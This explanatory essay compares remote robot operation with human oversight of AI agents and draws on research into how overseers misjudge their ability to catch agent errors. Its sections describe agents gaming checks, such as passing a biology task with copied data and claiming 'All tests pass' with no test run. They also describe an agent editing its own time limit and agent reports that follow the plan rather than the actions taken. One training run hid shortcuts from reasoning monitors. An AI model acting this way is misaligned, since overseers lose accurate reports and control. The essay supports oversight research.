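Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Many everyday agents fall outside that category. According to Mitchell and colleagues, an overseer under the Act should be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to the tendency to rely too much on the system, interpret its output, step in, and override, reverse or disregard that output.

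These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The 2028 date applies to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate and does not require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't prescribe a test either. Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance rules in general barely address whether overseers can realistically do what the rules require.

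An organisation might therefore try to comply by teaching its overseers about overreliance, without finding out whether the teaching works. In test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, 16 of the 60 drivers who were taught that the car could fail to detect obstacles still hit one.

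## Where does the comparison between remote control and AI oversight fail?

Even if overseers got feedback as quickly as operators do, the two groups could misjudge different things. Some differences should make overseers more likely to overrate themselves. Others could make them more modest, or mainly make their error harder to measure.

### The limit keeps moving

A remotely controlled arm that can reach 70 cm can do so whatever the target is, so an operator who has learned that length can keep using it. An overseer has no single figure to learn, because the share of defects they fix can vary widely between tasks. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 75% of the silent defects in the task about a club member's charges and 8% in another task, called Conflicts, but their confidence barely differed between tasks.

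Suppose a programmer with average ability believes that they catch half of all such defects:

Club charges: 50 ÷ 75 = 0.67, an underestimate
Conflicts: 50 ÷ 8 = 6.3, a large overestimate

To avoid both errors, the programmer would have to know beforehand which defects were hard to find. That may be difficult, since even the researchers who planted the defects didn't discover the difference in their pilot.

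The limit can also change within an hour. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in their first three tasks. After seeing how they had done, they fixed 51% in their last three. More of their checks tested something that could be wrong, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

An agent's recent performance may also affect how well people catch its mistakes. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the real drop could be much smaller. If the drop is real, people check less effectively after the agent's good work has given them less reason to worry.

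Overseers are therefore more likely than operators to misjudge their limit, and they may overestimate or underestimate it. An operator's limit also varies, because the narrowest gap they can drive through presumably widens when they are tired or in a hurry, but they can measure it again in an afternoon.

### The agent chooses its own steps

A robot arm goes more or less where its operator sends it, but someone who gives an AI agent a goal also leaves it to decide how to reach that goal. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that users hand over discretion as well as action. They call the difference between what a user requests and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can misread the goal when it makes a plan, or make a sound plan and then depart from it.

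Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether coding agents can do ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used one fly's data to stand in for all of them. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the allowed margin and passed. With invented numbers for four flies:

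| | Increase in speed with the light on (mm per second) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 2, 4, 5, 9 | 5 |
| Third fly copied for all four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 |

The average is right, but the copied data don't show how much the flies differed. If the agent had copied the fourth fly's data, the answer would have been 9. The scientists found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had worked, so an overseer who checked only the number would have approved it.

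An AI agent can sometimes get around a constraint by changing it. Remote operators don't normally have to worry about this, because a remotely driven robot can't widen a narrow gap to get through it. Passi and Singh recount a test of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

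Reading the agent's plan beforehand gives an overseer only partial protection. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares stated plans with recorded actions in 2,646 real coding sessions and reports that agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. These departures were often harmless, since they did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. But an overseer who studied the plan may mistake what the agent proposed for what it did.

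Overseers can take back some of the discretion by specifying the method, but they then do more of the thinking themselves. The biology team debated how much to specify. A sparse prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the answer, while a detailed one added intermediate steps and advice about the files. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but cost more to run.

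An agent's freedom gives overseers more kinds of error to miss. Overseers who allow for this won't overrate their control, and they might allow for it, because people tend to feel less in control as a machine does more. Marketing may counteract that tendency. Passi and Singh quote the announcement of an agent mode for ChatGPT, in which OpenAI assured users that "you're always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can interrupt it. They reply that a pause button helps only if the user can tell when to press it.

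### The agent writes part of the evidence

A camera can distort an operator's view, but the distortion is fairly consistent. If a low camera always makes gaps look 10 cm too wide, the operator can learn to subtract 10 cm. An agent's trace is harder to correct for, because it includes commentary and a summary written by the agent as well as an automatic log of its actions.

In the coding sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* covers, agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims in the final report. On average, the report mentioned about one action in eleven. Every summary leaves things out, so the more important question is whether the report describes what the agent did or what it had planned to do. The paper measures this with a "repair index":

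repair = share of the report's steps found in the plan − share found in the log

The steps have to appear in the same order to count. For example:

Plan: read, edit, run tests
Log: read, edit, edit
Report: read, edit, run tests
Repair: 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33

A positive number means the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. The median was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (correlation .55). Some of this correlation may be an artefact of the index, because a log that lacks many of the planned steps is also likely to lack steps that appear in the report. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records made little difference.

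Some of the agents' claims had no action behind them. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through test files without running a test. A person checked 99 claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle and found no supporting action in the log for 63 of them. A language model judged only 33 of the same claims unsupported. The 99 were difficult cases, so the figures don't show how often agents' claims are unsupported in general, but they suggest that an overseer who asks a second AI to check the first one's report may get too favourable an answer.

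Developers can also make an agent's account less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from its production models, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

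If those signs give a fair count, for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training there would have been 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

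All this makes overestimates more likely among overseers who rely on the agent's account. Overseers who have time to compare that account with the log may be better off than an operator with a single camera, who has no second record to check the picture against. Unlike a camera, an agent can also point out its own assumptions, as the web agent did when it raised Washington residency with one participant.

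### People can disagree about what is correct

A tape measure can show whether a robot will fit through a gap. The aquarium task had no such simple test. Ticket prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations: one based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only.

In the recipe task, only one of the ten lists matched the answer Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expected. They accepted three others as reasonable results that the agent had reached in a way they hadn't foreseen. If they had accepted only the expected answer, they would have counted nine failures instead of five. Participants also changed their minds during the task, for example by asking for a different format after seeing the result.

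The researchers had the same difficulty when participants judged finished tasks. They had planned to mark every answer as right or wrong, then realised that "insufficient information to confirm" was a fair answer for several tasks. Before analysing the results, one researcher had to decide which tasks those were.

The biology team also didn't agree on what would count as success. Its supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt might give the agent the solution, and asked, "What would we call cheating?" The fruit fly analysis got the right number by the wrong method, so whether it was correct depends on whether the method matters.

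Disagreements like these can turn the same overseer from a good judge of themselves into a poor one. Suppose that six of an agent's runs are wrong by anyone's standard and four more are wrong only by a strict one. The overseer rejects five of the six, accepts the other four, and believes they catch 80% of errors:

| Standard | Errors caught | Judged-to-actual ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0.96 |
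| Strict | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1.6 |

The overseer does nothing different in the second row. This mostly makes overestimation harder to measure, since it doesn't raise or lower people's opinions of themselves. But it could add to overestimation if someone who sees a fault in work they have already approved decides the work was good enough and never counts the fault as a miss.

### One person may have to watch many fast agents

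Most of the operators in the reaching and driving experiments controlled one machine and had time to look before they answered. A person overseeing an AI system may have to follow several agents, even for a single request. Passi and Singh describe a study of Magentic-One, a team of five agents with separate jobs such as planning, writing code and browsing the web. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

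People want to use agents in ways that make them harder to supervise. Eight of the twelve participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. One of them pointed out that checking such work would be difficult at scale, and another participant said it was hard to go back to a task they hadn't checked immediately.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect, and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. These times give an idea of how long thorough checking takes, although some of the extra time went on fixing the defect. If agents deliver 80 such tasks in an eight-hour day, the overseer has six minutes for each, about what the programmers spent when they missed the defect.

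Overseers can save time by checking a few well-chosen signs. In the biology laboratory, the lead researcher looked at a graph of a walking fly's left and right front legs. The legs should move alternately, so if the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it can't catch every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

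Supervisors with a heavier workload almost certainly miss more errors. They may not overestimate their control any more than others do, because someone in charge of twenty agents is unlikely to believe that they read everything. But busy people may not notice that they have stopped checking, as one interviewed AI user suspected. They would then catch fewer errors while believing they catch as many as before.

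### More information helped operators more clearly than overseers

Findings from the two jobs seem to conflict on the value of a better view. When Murphy and Morison added ground texture and shadows to the simulated robot arm's surroundings, people judged its reach more consistently. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave overseers a better trace display, the overseers found no more errors than before and were more confident when they missed one.

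The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Murphy and Morison measured how consistent people's answers were, not how confident people felt, and nobody measured whether the better trace display made overseers more consistent. Operators may also become more confident without becoming more accurate, which Weidensager and colleagues suspected had happened with their video grid.

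The difference more likely arose because the added information came from different sources. A shadow depends on the target's actual position, so it gives the operator new evidence about the distance. Most of the trace display rearranged information already in the agent's own record. Its ticks followed the trace even when the trace was wrong, so an overseer would see the same mistake again in a tidier form.

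If this explanation is right, overseers should benefit from evidence other than the agent's own account. The coding experiment offers some support, since Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants readily identified faulty code when an automatic check failed. But a comment beside the failed check explained what was wrong, which made the job much easier than judging a distance from a shadow. A closer equivalent would be showing the pizza buyer the cart's contents beside the agent's log, without pointing out that an item was missing.

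### Why the comparison is still worth making

Operators and overseers both act on a partial view, and they can't always tell what is missing from it. Gaps looked wider to the students in Butler's study when the camera didn't show the robot. Someone who reads only a coding agent's final report is missing far more information. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action an agent had taken, using only the agent's report. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

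A smooth interface can also make both groups think they know more than they do. A steady picture from a robot's camera may make the operator feel present, and a clear report may make the overseer feel that they watched the work. One participant who wrongly accepted an agent's answer said they could see the information they would have relied on themselves. Another said that only the specification display showed what the agent had failed to find, while the flowchart and citation displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

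This similarity doesn't depend on the overseer having anything like an arm, and it leads to a prediction that researchers could test in both jobs. Telling people what their view leaves out should lower their estimates of their own ability, even if they can't fill the gaps. An operator might see a note that the camera can't show the robot's sides, and an overseer might see "this summary mentions 5 of 59 actions". If both groups then judged their own ability more accurately, that would be evidence of a shared cause.

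### Distance may have little to do with it

But people also misjudge themselves when no camera, headset or agent is involved. They overestimate their reach at an ordinary table, sometimes by more than at a virtual one, and they often overrate their scores on hard quizzes. The programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident, even though they had all the code and could run it as often as they liked. Remote operators' overestimates may therefore reflect a general tendency rather than an effect of remote control.

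The strongest evidence against this view comes from the work with robots at Clemson, where watching through the camera turned people's slight caution about gaps into overestimation. Distance clearly affects some operators, but it seems to do so by changing how wide the gap or how large the robot looks. Overseers who read a written trace don't have to judge either, so the part of the operator's error that depends most on distance is the part least likely to appear in them.

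We found no study comparing how well people think they check work in person and at a distance. Researchers could ask people to check the same faulty work twice, once beside the colleague who did it and could answer questions, and once from an agent's trace, and to estimate each time how many of the faults they had caught. If they overestimated by the same amount both times, neither the distance nor the AI would be needed to explain the error.
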